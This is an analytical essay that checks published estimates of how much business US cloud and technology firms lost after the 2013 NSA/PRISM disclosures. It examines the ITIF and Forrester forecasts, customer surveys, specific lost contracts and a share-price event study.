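### The assumed starting shares

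Castro gave no source for the 85%, 80% and 75% of the foreign market that he expected American firms to hold without PRISM. These shares look high, because he also reported that companies outside North America had made $5.6 billion of the $13.5 billion that cloud providers invested in 2011. Investment isn't the same as market share, but companies that made 41% of the investment presumably hoped for more than 15% to 25% of their home markets.

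The most natural assumption is that a certain proportion of American firms' customers leave, so a lower starting share means a smaller loss. If each starting share were a third lower, so that American firms would have held 50% in 2016, the same proportional losses would total about $14 billion in the low case and $23 billion in the high case. If American firms instead lost 10 percentage points whatever their starting share, the loss in dollars would be the same whether they fell from 75% to 65% or from 50% to 40%.

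The starting shares matter even more to anyone comparing the forecast with actual market shares. Each percentage point of the foreign market in 2016 is worth $1.1 billion. If American firms ended up with 65% that year, Castro's baseline of 75% would imply a loss of $11.4 billion. If competition would have reduced their share to 70% anyway, the loss would be half that.

Castro expected American firms to lose some market share to ordinary competition even without the disclosures. If he had instead assumed that they would keep 85% of the foreign market, the market shares in his low case would have implied a three-year loss of about $37 billion, more than the $35 billion in his high case.

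### Its value as an early scenario

The best defence of Castro's estimate is that he offered it as a scenario and showed how he built it. ITIF called any estimate at that stage preliminary. Castro wrote that American providers "might" lose these amounts if their market share fell by 10 or 20 points, and his arithmetic is sound given those assumptions. Anyone who disagreed with an assumption could replace it and recalculate the total. Forrester did much the same later that month, commending his reasoning but doubting that customers would leave.

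Some of his choices also lowered the estimate. He left out any loss of American customers and any sales lost after 2016. He warned that losses could be greater if foreign governments put up trade barriers, but did not include these extra losses.

The calculation could have helped policymakers in August 2013 by showing that American firms would lose several billion dollars a year by 2016 if their foreign market share fell by 10 points. Even without advertising, the low-case loss for that year is about $6 billion. The survey was much too weak to show whether a drop of that size was likely, and it gave even less support to a 20-point drop.

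The high figure nevertheless got most of the attention. CBS News reported that PRISM "will cost" the industry an estimated $35 billion, leaving out the condition and the lower figure. ITIF's *Tech Companies Pay NSA Penalty* (2014), which publicised a radio interview with Castro, also mentioned only the $35 billion. The following year, ITIF said that the losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion (Fortune, 2015), but it did not calculate a new total.

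## Forrester's $180 billion estimate and its 2015 revision to $47 billion

Later in August 2013 James Staten, an analyst at Forrester, argued in a blog post that Castro's figure of $35 billion was too low and that the loss could reach $180 billion by 2016, the highest of the well-known estimates. In April 2015, after surveying foreign customers, Forrester published a new figure of $47 billion. Only $45 billion of the original $180 billion was a loss to American firms, so Forrester's total for those firms hardly changed, although trade publications mostly reported the new figure as a steep cut in the estimated damage.

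### The four parts of the $180 billion

Staten began with the $35 billion from Castro's high case and added three more losses. He argued that American companies would also avoid American cloud providers for their business abroad, and he put this loss at $10 billion. A company with French clients, for example, has reason to worry about US surveillance of those clients, wherever its head office is.

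Staten then pointed out that nearly every developed country has an intelligence service like the NSA. He expected customers to lose confidence in non-American cloud providers too as they learned more about foreign surveillance, which would cost those providers another $35 billion. The largest part of the estimate, $100 billion, was for hosting and outsourcing, the older contracts under which an outside firm runs a customer's systems. Forrester estimated that this market was three times the size of the cloud market, and three times $35 billion is roughly $100 billion. Staten assigned this loss to non-American providers as well.

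American cloud providers therefore account for at most $45 billion, a quarter of the total. Their foreign competitors would lose the other $135 billion. Staten's wording could mean that the $100 billion already includes the $35 billion for foreign cloud providers, but then the total would be only $145 billion.

The calculation has more serious problems. Staten got the $35 billion for foreign cloud providers by assuming that they would serve half the world market, which he credited to ITIF. Castro had instead estimated that about half of the customers would be outside the United States, and that American firms would serve most of them. By Castro's figures, foreign providers would earn about $57 billion outside the United States over the three years. If they lost up to 20% of that, as Staten assumed, the loss would be up to about $11 billion.

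Staten also called the total a "net loss" for the industry, although he didn't subtract any gains. In Castro's scenario, foreign competitors win the customers that American providers lose, so the revenue is lost to American firms but not to the industry as a whole.

Staten equated the $180 billion with a fall of about 25% in the IT services market by 2016. This can't be right, since he assumed that no group of providers would lose more than 20% of its business. He seems to have divided a three-year loss by one year's sales. If $180 billion is a quarter of the market, the market is worth $720 billion, and the cloud's share of that is $180 billion, close to Gartner's forecast for 2016 alone. Measured against three years of sales at $720 billion a year, the loss is about 8%.

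These errors matter less because Staten himself called the result "probably unrealistic". Companies had been moving work to outside suppliers for years, he wrote, and few could honestly claim to have kept all their data in-house, given how many employees used services such as Dropbox. Leaving those suppliers would often be too expensive or complicated. A company that was a prime target for surveillance was probably being watched from inside its own network anyway.

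Lemos (2013), in *NSA Snooping Likely to Damage U.S. Cloud Services Industry*, reported that Staten considered a loss of 3% to 5% more reasonable than 25%. If 25% is $180 billion, 3% to 5% would be $22 billion to $36 billion for all providers worldwide. If American cloud providers bore a quarter of that loss, as in the original calculation, they would lose $5 billion to $9 billion, well below Castro's low case.

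### How a worldwide figure became an American loss

Forrester's notice promoting the post made a misreading more likely. It repeated the $180 billion figure and mentioned the losses to foreign providers, but left out Staten's remark that the picture was probably unrealistic.

Lemos included Staten's doubts but described the $100 billion as a loss to American companies that manage customers' systems. In November, Johnson (2013), in *NSA spying could prove costly to Internet businesses, experts say*, reported the $180 billion total as an annual loss to American cloud providers. Staten's figure for those providers was $45 billion over three years, or $15 billion a year, so Johnson's figure was 12 times too high.

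The figure also appeared in *Surveillance Costs* (Kehl, Bankston et al., 2014), a widely read policy paper from the think tank New America. The paper correctly explained that Staten's total included losses to foreign providers, but listed it beside Castro's estimate in a chapter on direct costs to American companies. A Gizmodo article on much of the same material combined the two forecasts into a single range of $22 billion to $180 billion. The forecasts cover different losses, because three-quarters of the $180 billion falls on firms that Castro expected to benefit.

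### The 2014 survey

In June and July 2014, Forrester asked business and technology decision-makers, by phone and online, whether their companies had "explicitly halted or reduced" spending with US companies on internet-based services in the past year because of security concerns. Of the 1,668 respondents outside the United States, 26% said yes, according to The Register's *Snowden didn't scare many out of US clouds says Forrester*. Staten and Edward Ferrara, a Forrester security analyst, published the results in April 2015.

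Some reports give a much larger sample. Nextgov's *Foreign Tech Firms Seemingly Unfazed By NSA Surveillance Revelations* (2015), for example, attributes the 26% to a survey of more than 3,000 businesses. According to *Fears about Prism's long-term impact on cloud declared "overblown"* (2015), Forrester questioned 3,190 people in nine countries, including the United States. The 1,668 are probably the respondents from the other eight countries, and the remaining 1,500 or so the Americans.

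Those eight countries were Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, India, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Forrester did not survey China or Russia, where Cisco's orders were falling fast. Its results therefore cover mostly countries friendly to the United States and could understate the reaction elsewhere.

Forrester then asked the companies that had cut their spending why they did. Of 427 respondents, 34% named fear of spying by intelligence agencies. Others cited local laws on where they could keep data, or said they were more comfortable with a supplier from their own country.

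About 145 people named spying, which is 9% of the 1,668. SiliconANGLE multiplied the two percentages to get this figure for its headline, *NSA spying caused 9 percent of foreign firms to dump U.S. clouds* (2015). The Register declined to do this because Forrester had not explained exactly how the samples were related. The arithmetic is probably sound, since 427 is 25.6% of 1,668 and the 427 are almost certainly the people who had answered yes.

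The meaning of the 9% is less clear, because it is a share of respondents rather than of spending. It also includes companies that only reduced their spending, so "dump" is too strong.

The reasons overlap too. All 427 had already said that they cut spending because of security concerns, which Forrester described as related to PRISM. Someone who then cited a preference for domestic suppliers may have formed that preference because of Snowden. The 9% leaves such people out if respondents could give only one reason, and includes people for whom spying was a minor consideration if they could give several. The safest reading is that about 9% of respondents gave spying as a reason for cutting their spending, and that the share who cut it because of the disclosures was at most 26%, as far as their answers can be trusted.

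Forrester's 9% is close to the 10% of foreign respondents in the Cloud Security Alliance survey who had cancelled a project. Forrester's sample was eight times as large and was not recruited through an open link, so it is much better evidence that a modest minority of customers reacted. But Castro and Forrester estimated very different losses from similar percentages.

### From the survey to $47 billion

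Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact* estimated the loss to American cloud and outsourcing firms at $47 billion over three years. Ferrara (2015) explained in *Government Spying Will Cost US Vendors Fewer Billions Than Initial Estimates* that traditional outsourcers incurred most of the loss. Lost cloud revenue came to just over $500 million between 2014 and 2016, or about 1% of the total.

The next table compares this with Staten's calculation of 2013.

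| Loss over three years | 2013 scenario | 2015 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud providers, from foreign customers | $35bn | just over $0.5bn |
| US cloud providers, from US customers' work abroad | $10bn | not included |
| US outsourcing and hosting firms | not included | about $46.5bn |
| Foreign cloud providers | $35bn | not included |
| Foreign outsourcing and hosting firms | $100bn | not included |
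| **All firms** | **$180bn** | **$47bn** |
| **US firms only** | **$45bn** | **$47bn** |

Most of the apparent reduction comes from leaving out foreign firms. The two totals for American firms are nearly equal, but only by coincidence, because they measure almost entirely different losses. The 2015 revision cut the expected loss to American cloud providers by about 99% and added a loss to American outsourcers. In 2013, Staten had assumed that distrust would cost foreign outsourcers $100 billion but, strangely, had not counted any loss to American ones.

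The cloud figure is more useful for judging Castro's forecast, because both cover sales to foreign customers from 2014 to 2016. Castro's range of $21.5 billion to $35 billion is roughly 40 to 70 times as large. Some of the difference comes from the advertising revenue in his market totals, but even without it his range is 20 to 40 times Forrester's figure.

Forrester said little publicly about how it converted survey answers into a dollar estimate. Its announcement described an analysis of the "pullback" in foreign companies' spending, and Telecompaper's *US vendors lose USD 47 bln in sales after NSA leak* mentioned interviews with businesses and vendors. Neither gives the average company's spending cut or the size of the market to which Forrester applied the cuts.

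A loss of $500 million implies very small cuts in cloud spending for companies that had "halted or reduced" it because of a security worry. Castro's figures imply that American providers would have earned about $115 billion abroad over the three years, excluding advertising, and $500 million is 0.4% of that. If 9% of customers cut their spending, and they were of average size, their American cloud bills fell by about 5% on average. If all 26% did, the average cut was under 2%.

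Forrester may have used a much smaller estimate of the market, or the companies that left may already have been spending little on American cloud services. Nextgov reported that respondents kept an average of only 33% of their data outside their own premises, which limits how much they could have moved and would explain why a quarter of companies could react while revenue barely changed.

The $46.5 billion for outsourcing is harder to justify. The survey question was about internet-based services, with cloud and online services or outsourcing as examples, so a respondent could have answered yes without changing a traditional outsourcing contract. Many such contracts would not yet have come up for renewal when Forrester ran the survey. The interviews with vendors may have filled this gap, but nobody can check that without the calculation.

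It is also unclear whether the $47 billion covers every company that cut spending or only those that gave spying as a reason. If it covers all of them, and those that feared spying cut as much as the others, fear of spying accounts for about $16 billion. The rest would reflect local laws and a preference for domestic suppliers, some of which would have existed without the disclosures.

The $47 billion is itself mostly a forecast. Forrester surveyed customers in mid-2014 about the previous year, and published its total when almost two of the three years were still to come. Its later forecasts don't suggest that customers were leaving the cloud in general. In 2016 it raised its projection of cloud revenue in 2020 to 23% above what it had forecast in 2014, according to Nextgov's *Cloud's long shadow darkens prospects for on-prem systems* (2016), though that projection doesn't separate American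 providers from foreign ones.

### Encryption as an alternative to leaving

Forrester attributed the small cloud loss to customers taking charge of their own security instead of leaving. Staten had recommended this in 2013, calling it "bring your own encryption". The customer scrambles its data before sending it to the provider and keeps the key. If a government orders the provider to hand over the data, the provider can supply only the scrambled version. The government then has to go to the customer for the key, so it can no longer get readable data through the provider without the customer's knowledge.

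This works well for storage and backup, where the provider only has to keep the data safe, but less well when the provider has to search the data or calculate with it, which normally requires decrypting it. In its 2015 study, Forrester praised an Amazon service that encrypts data with keys the customer controls. The customer still has to trust Amazon, because Amazon does the encrypting.

More than 90% of those surveyed said the leak had led to more use of encryption. Channelweb's *PRISM impact on cloud was 'overblown'* quotes Ferrara as saying this bore out Forrester's earlier prediction that foreign companies would stay with their American partners and manage their own security. The prediction held up well, since about three-quarters of the foreign companies had not cut their spending.

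The survey is weaker evidence that they stayed because of encryption. If both percentages describe the same respondents, at least 16% of them both used more encryption and cut their spending with American firms. That is most of the 26% who cut spending, so for most of that group encryption was not a substitute for leaving. Companies also encrypt data to protect it from criminals, and many of those that stayed might have stayed without encryption. Because nearly all respondents used more encryption, there were too few others to compare them with.

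### Why distrustful customers kept buying

Many of the companies that stayed did not trust their suppliers. In the same survey, 53% of foreign respondents said they would not trust US companies with any critical business data. Only 8% would trust an American outsourcer with their intellectual property, 7% with financial records and 4% with patients' records. Forrester's public results don't include the same figures from before the disclosures or for suppliers from other countries, so it is unclear how much of this distrust was new or specific to American firms. A hospital, for example, may be unwilling to give patients' records to any outside company.

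A company can distrust a supplier with some of its data and still rent computing from it for everything else. If the company has always kept its financial records on its own servers, refusing to give them to an American firm costs that firm nothing this year, but it limits how much the firm can sell to the company later. The companies surveyed already kept about two-thirds of their data in-house, and those were probably the data they worried about most.

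Customers also needed a better alternative to switch to. Almost a third of respondents worried about spying by other governments, including their own. Kehl and colleagues noted that, besides the cost of switching, some markets had too few alternative suppliers offering comparable products at the same price. Buyers in that position may renew their contracts even if they strongly dislike the supplier.

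Distrust can also change the terms of a sale without preventing it. In February and March 2014, NTT Communications, a Japanese telecoms company that also sells cloud services, surveyed 1,000 technology decision-makers in France, Germany, Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and the United States. Pinsent Masons reported that 52% were checking cloud providers more carefully than ever, and 38% had changed their buying conditions. These checks take up the buyer's time and may force the supplier to spend more on security or accept a lower price. An estimate of lost customers would not include these effects.

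The same survey points to a loss that Forrester could have missed. Of the respondents who did not yet use the cloud, 62% said the disclosures had prevented them from moving to it. Forrester asked about companies that had halted or reduced their spending, which a company that had never bought cloud services could not do. The 62% is probably too high, because companies could easily blame the NSA for a move they were already putting off, and some may have moved a year later. But even a small fraction of them could have added substantially to a cloud loss of only $500 million.

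## Lost contracts and company statements collected as evidence

Two think tanks looked for evidence that particular firms had lost particular sales, which forecasts and surveys cannot show. Kehl and colleagues collected cases for New America in *Surveillance Costs* (July 2014), and Castro and McQuinn did the same for ITIF in *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* (June 2015).

Both think tanks wanted Congress to restrain the NSA. Kehl and colleagues published as senators were about to introduce a new version of the USA FREEDOM Act, a bill to end the bulk collection of records, and had given members of Congress a preview two weeks earlier. Castro and McQuinn wrote after Congress had passed the act, and asked it to go further. A long list of damaged companies helped both arguments, so the cases are worth comparing with what the companies and their customers said at the time.

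Castro and McQuinn wrote that the economic impact would "likely far exceed" ITIF's earlier figure of $35 billion because the whole technology industry, not only the cloud sector, had "under-performed". They gave no new total, no method for calculating one, and no baseline for the under-performance. Fortune reported the claim under the headline *NSA spying is going to cost the tech sector much more than we thought* (Groden, 2015), which left out the word "likely".

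The individual cases would not establish the claim even if all of them were sound. The $35 billion was Castro's high forecast for cloud services alone. Two months before Castro and McQuinn made the claim, Forrester had put cloud losses at just over $500 million. If that was right, the rest of the industry would have had to lose more than $34 billion for the total to reach $35 billion. Forrester's estimate for outsourcing and hosting firms, about $46.5 billion, was large enough, but Castro and McQuinn relied on individual cases and did not cite it.

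The two reports are not independent either. Most of the prominent cases appear in both, and Castro and McQuinn cite only New America's paper for lost Chinese sales at IBM, Microsoft and Hewlett-Packard (HP). They also overstated some of the evidence, writing that Cisco's chief executive had cited the NSA as "the factor" behind steep falls in sales, then quoting him calling it "a factor in China".

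### Verizon's contract with the German government

Germany's decision to drop Verizon, the US telephone company, is the best-documented case, because the customer itself gave surveillance as a reason. Since 2010 Verizon had provided infrastructure for the network linking German ministries in Berlin and Bonn. In June 2014 the Interior Ministry announced that Deutsche Telekom would take over. According to Fox Business' *German Gov't Cancels Verizon Contract in Wake of U.S. Spying Row*, the ministry's statement referred to ties the NSA affair had revealed between intelligence agencies and companies. A ministry spokesman said there were signs that the law obliged Verizon to provide certain things to the NSA, and called this "one of the reasons" for ending the work.

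Germany had other reasons for dropping Verizon besides the Snowden disclosures. The ministry also mentioned the growing danger from viruses, and Deutsche Telekom already carried the government's most sensitive communications. Light Reading's *Verizon's German Deal Could Be Just the First to Fall* quotes an Associated Press report that Germany "had been reconsidering those contracts for some time". In March 2013, about three months before the PRISM reports, the government had sent parliament's budget committee a plan for reorganising public networks, the Bundesregierung's *Gesamtstrategie IT-Netze der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (2013). Verizon might therefore have lost the work anyway. But a reorganisation doesn't require dropping an American supplier, and the disclosures probably at least made that choice easier.

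Verizon's contract was due to expire in 2015 and the government planned to phase the company out by then, so Verizon mainly lost the chance of a renewal. News reports gave no value for the contract.

Verizon disputed the reasoning. The head of its German unit said that the unit was a German company and followed German law, and Verizon said that Washington could not compel it to hand over data stored abroad. According to a news report quoted in emptywheel's *Verizon in the Cloud* (2014), Verizon's American staff had written talking points about the NSA for its overseas sales team by the autumn of 2013, which suggests that customers were already asking about the issue.

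### Boeing's lost fighter contract in Brazil

In December 2013 Brazil chose the Swedish firm Saab over Boeing for a $4.5 billion contract to replace its fighter jets. Kehl and colleagues describe Boeing as the earlier frontrunner and rely on two people to link its defeat to surveillance. An unnamed government official quoted by Reuters blamed "the NSA problem", and the former trade secretary Welber Barral suggested that Boeing would have won a year earlier.

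When the defence minister, Celso Amorim, announced the decision, he instead cited the aircraft's performance, Saab's willingness to share technology, and cost. Governments often give technical reasons for political choices, so his explanation doesn't settle the matter. But the main evidence that the disclosures affected the decision comes from one anonymous official, and Barral's remark could also be explained by anything else that changed that year.

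Boeing was the frontrunner, but it might have lost the contract even without the disclosures. If it had a 60% chance of winning and the disclosures cut that chance to zero, its expected loss was $2.7 billion in revenue. That revenue would have been spread over years of deliveries, and only part of it would have been profit.

Boeing's lost contract in Brazil also probably tells us little about technology sales. Brazilian television reported in September 2013 that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff. If she turned Boeing down for that reason, she was punishing the US government, so the loss resulted from the disclosures but was not a market penalty. Castro and McQuinn list it as a case from outside the technology sector.

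### ServInt's foreign customers

ServInt, a web-hosting company in Virginia, is a better example of customers leaving because they distrusted an American supplier. Kehl and colleagues reported that foreign clients' share of its business had fallen from about 60% to 30%. Christian Dawson, its chief operating officer, said clients had told him they would no longer let a US-based company host their data.

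The size of ServInt's loss is unclear. When New America's paper came out, Strohm (2014) reported in *Tech Companies Reel as NSA's Spying Tarnishes Reputations*, from an interview with Dawson, that ServInt had seen a 30% decline in foreign customers. If ServInt began with 100 customers, 60 of them foreign, and kept all 40 Americans, a 30% decline would leave 42 foreign customers, or 51% of the total. For the foreign share to fall to 30%, only about 17 could remain, a decline of more than 70%.

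Both figures could be garbled versions of a fall of 30 percentage points. The foreign share could also have fallen partly because ServInt gained American customers. For example, if ServInt's total stayed at 100 customers while the foreign share fell from 60% to 30%, the number of American customers would have risen from 40 to 70.

Dawson also chaired the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group that represented companies such as Dell and Rackspace in Washington. He knew better than any outside analyst why his customers left, but he had a reason to describe the damage in the strongest terms. Neither think tank gave ServInt's revenue, so readers cannot calculate the loss in dollars.

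### Salesforce's $124 million loss

Castro and McQuinn wrote that Salesforce, which sells cloud software for managing customer relations, "faced major short-term sales losses" and had a $124 million deficit in the quarter after the revelations. The company did have that deficit, but no sales losses appear in its results.

Salesforce (2013) reported that revenue rose 36% to $1.08 billion in the August to October quarter, and it raised its forecast for the year. Its net loss shrank from $220.3 million a year earlier to $124.4 million, according to eWeek's *Salesforce Revenue Up 36 Percent, Gets Closer to Profitability*. Its expenses had exceeded its revenue for several quarters, as finanzen.at (2013) noted, and its sales were growing in Europe and Asia as well as the Americas.

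Much of the net loss in Salesforce's accounts came from paying staff in shares ($142 million), writing down assets acquired with other companies ($49 million), and interest that it did not pay in cash ($13 million). These expenses total $204 million, well over the net loss. Under the company's preferred measure, which excludes them and uses a different tax rate, it made a profit of 9 cents a share.

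In July Salesforce had completed its purchase of ExactTarget, a marketing software company, for $2.5 billion. Salesforce credited the purchase with part of its revenue growth but did not blame it for the loss. The 36% rise in revenue could therefore hide weaker growth in the original business. Business under contract but not yet billed is a better sign of new sales, and it rose by 40% to about $4.2 billion. A year later revenue was up another 29% and the quarterly loss was down to $38.9 million (Huddleston, 2014, *Salesforce revenue grows, but shares dip on disappointing outlook*).

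Salesforce may still have lost a large German insurer as a customer. Castro and McQuinn say the insurer had planned to use Salesforce for its customer database but changed its mind after the disclosures. This case is much more relevant than the quarterly loss, but they don't name the insurer or give the contract's value.

Another of Castro and McQuinn's examples shows that a sale lost by one American firm can go to another. Birst, an American software company, had to find a partner in Europe because its European customers did not want their data hosted in North America. The headline of the article they cite names the partner as Amazon's cloud business in Ireland. Birst had extra trouble and expense, but the hosting stayed with an American company.

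### IBM, Qualcomm, Microsoft and HP in China

Kehl and colleagues wrote that Qualcomm, IBM, Microsoft and HP all reported lower sales in China in late 2013 "as a result of the NSA revelations". They cite two news articles, one of which is only about Qualcomm. The companies' own statements on record are weaker, and IBM's is close to the opposite.

IBM's sales in China fell by 22% in the third quarter of 2013, and its hardware sales there fell by 40%. Its shares dropped by 6.4% the day after it published these results, reducing its market value by $12.9 billion. In December, a Louisiana pension fund sued IBM, alleging that Chinese customers had abruptly cut ties with the company because of PRISM and that executives had concealed this from shareholders.

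IBM's general counsel, Weber (2013), called the suit *Louisiana Sheriffs' Pension and Relief Fund v. IBM* a "wild conspiracy theory" and said it confused PRISM with a cybersecurity bill that IBM had supported. IBM was not among the nine companies in the original PRISM reports. According to Fudzilla (2014), IBM had attributed the fall in hardware sales partly to delays in Chinese purchasing.

The fund dropped its suit against IBM in May 2014. Stempel reported in *Shareholder ends lawsuit against IBM over China risks, NSA scandal* that the fund's lawyer cited further investigation in the United States and China, as well as information from talks with IBM's lawyers, but would not say what the investigation had found. No court ruled on the allegations. The fund would have had to prove concealment as well as lost business, so the withdrawal doesn't show that IBM lost no business because of the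 NSA. But the fund and its lawyers had a strong financial reason to find Chinese customers who had left over PRISM, and they gave up after looking for them. Kehl and colleagues included IBM in their list in July 2014.

IBM also faced a "de-IOE" movement in China that predated the disclosures. Its aim was to replace the IBM servers, Oracle databases and EMC storage that large Chinese companies relied on. It began several years before the disclosures at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, which wanted cheaper systems that it could expand more easily. Castro and McQuinn describe the movement as a government campaign aimed at state-owned banks and give no starting date. The disclosures gave officials a new argument for the policy, but IBM would have lost some of these sales without them.

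Paul Jacobs, chief executive of the mobile phone chipmaker Qualcomm, said in November 2013 that the company was "definitely seeing increased pressure" in China. *China Targets Qualcomm With Antitrust Probe* (Vranicar, 2013) reported that he attributed this to the NSA revelations and to Washington's restrictions on Chinese technology companies. Castro and McQuinn acknowledge that Qualcomm still expected its Chinese sales to grow.

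Within days of his remark, Qualcomm (2013) disclosed that China had opened an antitrust investigation into the company. It said the substance of the investigation was confidential and that it knew of no specific charge. *Qualcomm says China launches antitrust probe* (2013) put the company's Chinese revenue at more than $1 billion in the previous quarter, which is the business Qualcomm had at risk rather than an estimate of what it lost.

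The evidence about Microsoft is mixed. Business Standard's *Snooping saga* reported in March 2014 that Microsoft had lost customers, including the Brazilian government. Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, said in June that the reaction to the disclosures was "getting worse, not better". But a Microsoft spokesman told Strohm in July, for Bloomberg's coverage of New America's report, that the company had not yet seen a significant effect on its business. These statements may all be true, since a company of Microsoft's size could lose some government contracts without a significant effect. They don't support the claim that Microsoft had reported a fall in Chinese sales because of the NSA.

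There is even less evidence about HP. Neither think tank quotes HP on surveillance or gives a figure for its sales in China.

### The Chinese state purchasing list

In February 2015 Reuters published an analysis of the list of products that China's central government had approved for routine purchases. Cisco had 60 products on the list in 2012 and none by late 2014, according to Fortune's *China drops Apple, Cisco & Intel for state purchases* (2015). Apple, the software firm Citrix and Intel's security business McAfee were also no longer on it. The number of foreign technology brands on the list fell by a third, and fewer than half of the foreign brands with security products remained.

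The list matters less than these numbers suggest. It covers smaller purchases by central ministries and does not bind local governments, state-owned companies or the armed forces. Ministries can also buy unlisted products through competitive tenders, as Republikein's *China drops leading tech brands for certain state purchases* explains, so Castro and McQuinn were wrong to write that government bodies can buy only what is on the list. Fortune corrected its story on this point. The corrected version, *Why China is making life miserable for big U.S. tech* (Cendrowski, 2015), reported that Cisco said it could still sell to Chinese governments, and that Intel said McAfee had not applied for that year's list. Apple had meanwhile posted record sales, largely because of the iPhone's success in China.

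Chinese experts linked the change to the disclosures. The researcher Mei Xinyu said in *China moves against major US tech firms* (2015) that the main reason was national security and called it "the effect of Snowden and PRISM". Tu Xinquan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Reuters that Snowden had made surveillance a real concern for China's top leaders.

An executive at a Western technology firm, speaking anonymously, called the security concerns a pretext for building up Chinese suppliers. Changes to the list give this view some support. It grew by more than 2,000 products in two years, to just under 5,000, and almost all of the increase came from local makers. HP and Dell stayed on it, although the NSA catalogue of December 2013 had included tools for both companies' equipment. If officials were removing products mainly because the NSA could tamper with them, they would have had good reason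 to remove HP's and Dell's too.

Ordinary favouritism towards local firms does not easily explain why Cisco was removed completely while HP and Dell stayed on the list. Distrust of network equipment, or anger at Cisco specifically, fits better. However, Reuters gave Cisco's total only for 2012 and late 2014, so some of the 60 products may have been removed before June 2013. The list also does not record how much the ministries bought, so nobody can calculate the lost sales from it.

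China's plans for its banks could have cost American firms far more. In January 2015 the government adopted rules that would have made the banks' suppliers hand over secret source code. Cendrowski thought the rules would shut American firms out of billions of dollars of contracts. China suspended them in April under American pressure, and they were still on hold when Castro and McQuinn published two months later.

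### What the cases add up to

The table ranks the cases by how well the evidence connects them with the disclosures.

| Case | Evidence of a link | Known value of lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon in Germany | Strong: the customer gave surveillance as a reason | None published |
| ServInt | Fairly strong: customers' reasons, as its own executive reported them | None published |
| Chinese purchasing list | Moderate: Chinese experts cite Snowden, but the list also favoured local firms | None published |
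| Boeing in Brazil | Moderate: an anonymous official against the minister's stated reasons | Up to $4.5bn |
| Qualcomm | Weak: "pressure", but the company expected sales to grow | None published |
| Microsoft | Weak: some lost customers, no significant effect overall | None published |
| IBM in China | Weak: sales fell, but the shareholder withdrew the suit | None published |
| HP in China | None beyond the think tanks' assertion | None published |
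| Salesforce's quarterly loss | None: revenue rose and the loss shrank | None |

Boeing's lost contract, which was for fighter jets, is the only one with a price. Its full value equals 13% of the $35 billion that ITIF expected losses to exceed. Nobody published a figure for the sales that any technology firm lost, so the documented total for those firms is zero.

Adding the $4.5 billion, Salesforce's $124 million and the $12.9 billion fall in IBM's market value would give a meaningless total of about $17.5 billion. The first figure is the price of a contract, the second is an accounting loss that had other causes, and the third reflects investors' reaction to a whole quarter's results.

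Kehl and colleagues also report that IBM was spending more than $1 billion on data centres abroad to reassure foreign customers. This is a cost rather than a lost sale, and IBM could earn money from the data centres, so only the extra expense of building them abroad rather than in the cheapest location would count as damage.

### Why a list of cases can mislead in both directions

American firms lose foreign contracts every year. Suppose they normally lose 5,000 of the 10,000 they bid for. After the disclosures, a researcher who searches for losses that someone blamed on the NSA will find some, even if the total is still 5,000. To tell whether firms were losing more often, the researcher would also need to count the contracts they won, which neither think tank tried to do.

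The firms giving these explanations also have reasons to blame the government. Microsoft and several other companies in these reports belonged to a coalition campaigning for limits on the NSA.

Such a list can also omit gains. Kehl and colleagues note that revenue at Silent Circle, which sold encrypted communications, rose by 400% after the disclosures, but they mention the company because it then closed its email service. Lavabit, another American provider of secure email, had a surge in new accounts and then shut down entirely after the government demanded information about its encryption keys. Its business was destroyed by a legal order rather than by customers' distrust.

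There are equally good reasons to think the lists miss real losses. The main one is that American firms can't report contracts they don't know they lost. Chris Hopfensperger of BSA, a software trade association, told Strohm that if a customer goes straight to a foreign supplier, "you never know that you didn't get the call". Some foreign companies were leaving American firms off their invitations to bid, and James Staten, the Forrester analyst, had seen German companies do so explicitly.

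Large companies may also keep quiet about customers they know they have lost, because publicity could encourage others to leave. Journalists rarely report the loss of small contracts, although together these could be worth more than the famous ones. Dawson called these small losses "death by a thousand paper cuts". He and Hopfensperger both said that an exact dollar figure was impossible, although the industries they represented would have gained from a large, credible estimate of the damage.

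## Share prices, exports and cloud market share after 2013

Share prices and market shares cover entire companies or markets, including the contracts that firms won and the potential customers who never approached them. They therefore avoid the selection problem in the think tanks' lists of lost contracts, but they don't show why anyone bought or sold.

### How share prices reacted

If a firm's shares fall when news breaks, investors probably expect the firm to earn less. An event study measures that fall. The researcher uses an earlier period to estimate how a share usually moves with the market, and from that calculates the return it should have had on the day of the news. The difference is the abnormal return, the part of the price change that the movement of the whole market does not explain:

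**Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

Here β is how strongly the share usually responds to the market, and α is its average daily change when the market is flat. If β is 1.2, α is zero and the market falls by 0.5%, the share should fall by 0.6%. If the share falls by 1.1% instead, its abnormal return is −0.5%. Averaging abnormal returns over many companies cancels out some of their unrelated news, and adding them up over successive days gives a cumulative abnormal return.

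*NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches* (Sinanaj, Cziesla and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to 27 disclosures about named companies between June 2013 and March 2014, 18 of which concerned American companies. The researchers estimated each share's normal returns from 150 trading days, then measured its abnormal returns from the day before the news to the day after.

| Trading day | Average abnormal return | Cumulative average | p-value of the cumulative average |
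|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the news | −0.25% | −0.25% | 0.164 |
| Day of the news | −0.27% | −0.52% | 0.037 |
| Day after the news | +0.12% | −0.40% | 0.170 |

By the day of the news, the average fall was 0.52%. The p-value, which is the probability of a fall at least this large if the disclosures had no effect, was below the usual threshold of 0.05. But this was a one-tailed test, which counts only falls as evidence. A two-tailed test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would give a p-value of about 0.074, above the threshold. A day later the average fall had shrunk to 0.40%, and 14 of the 27 shares were up. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang had earlier found that ordinary data breaches also hurt share prices significantly on the day of the announcement, and that the effect then faded.

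IBM was worth about $200 billion in October 2013, so a fall of 0.52% would have cost its shareholders about $1 billion. That loss reflects a change in the value of all the future profits investors expect, so the matching loss of sales in any one year is smaller. If investors pay 15 times a company's yearly profit, a $1 billion fall means they expect about $70 million less profit a year. If the company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, they expect it to sell about $350 million less a year.

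The study is too small to support a much stronger conclusion. Its three-day result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.3% to a rise of about 0.4%. For a company of IBM's size, that range runs from a loss of $2.5 billion in market value to a gain of almost $1 billion.

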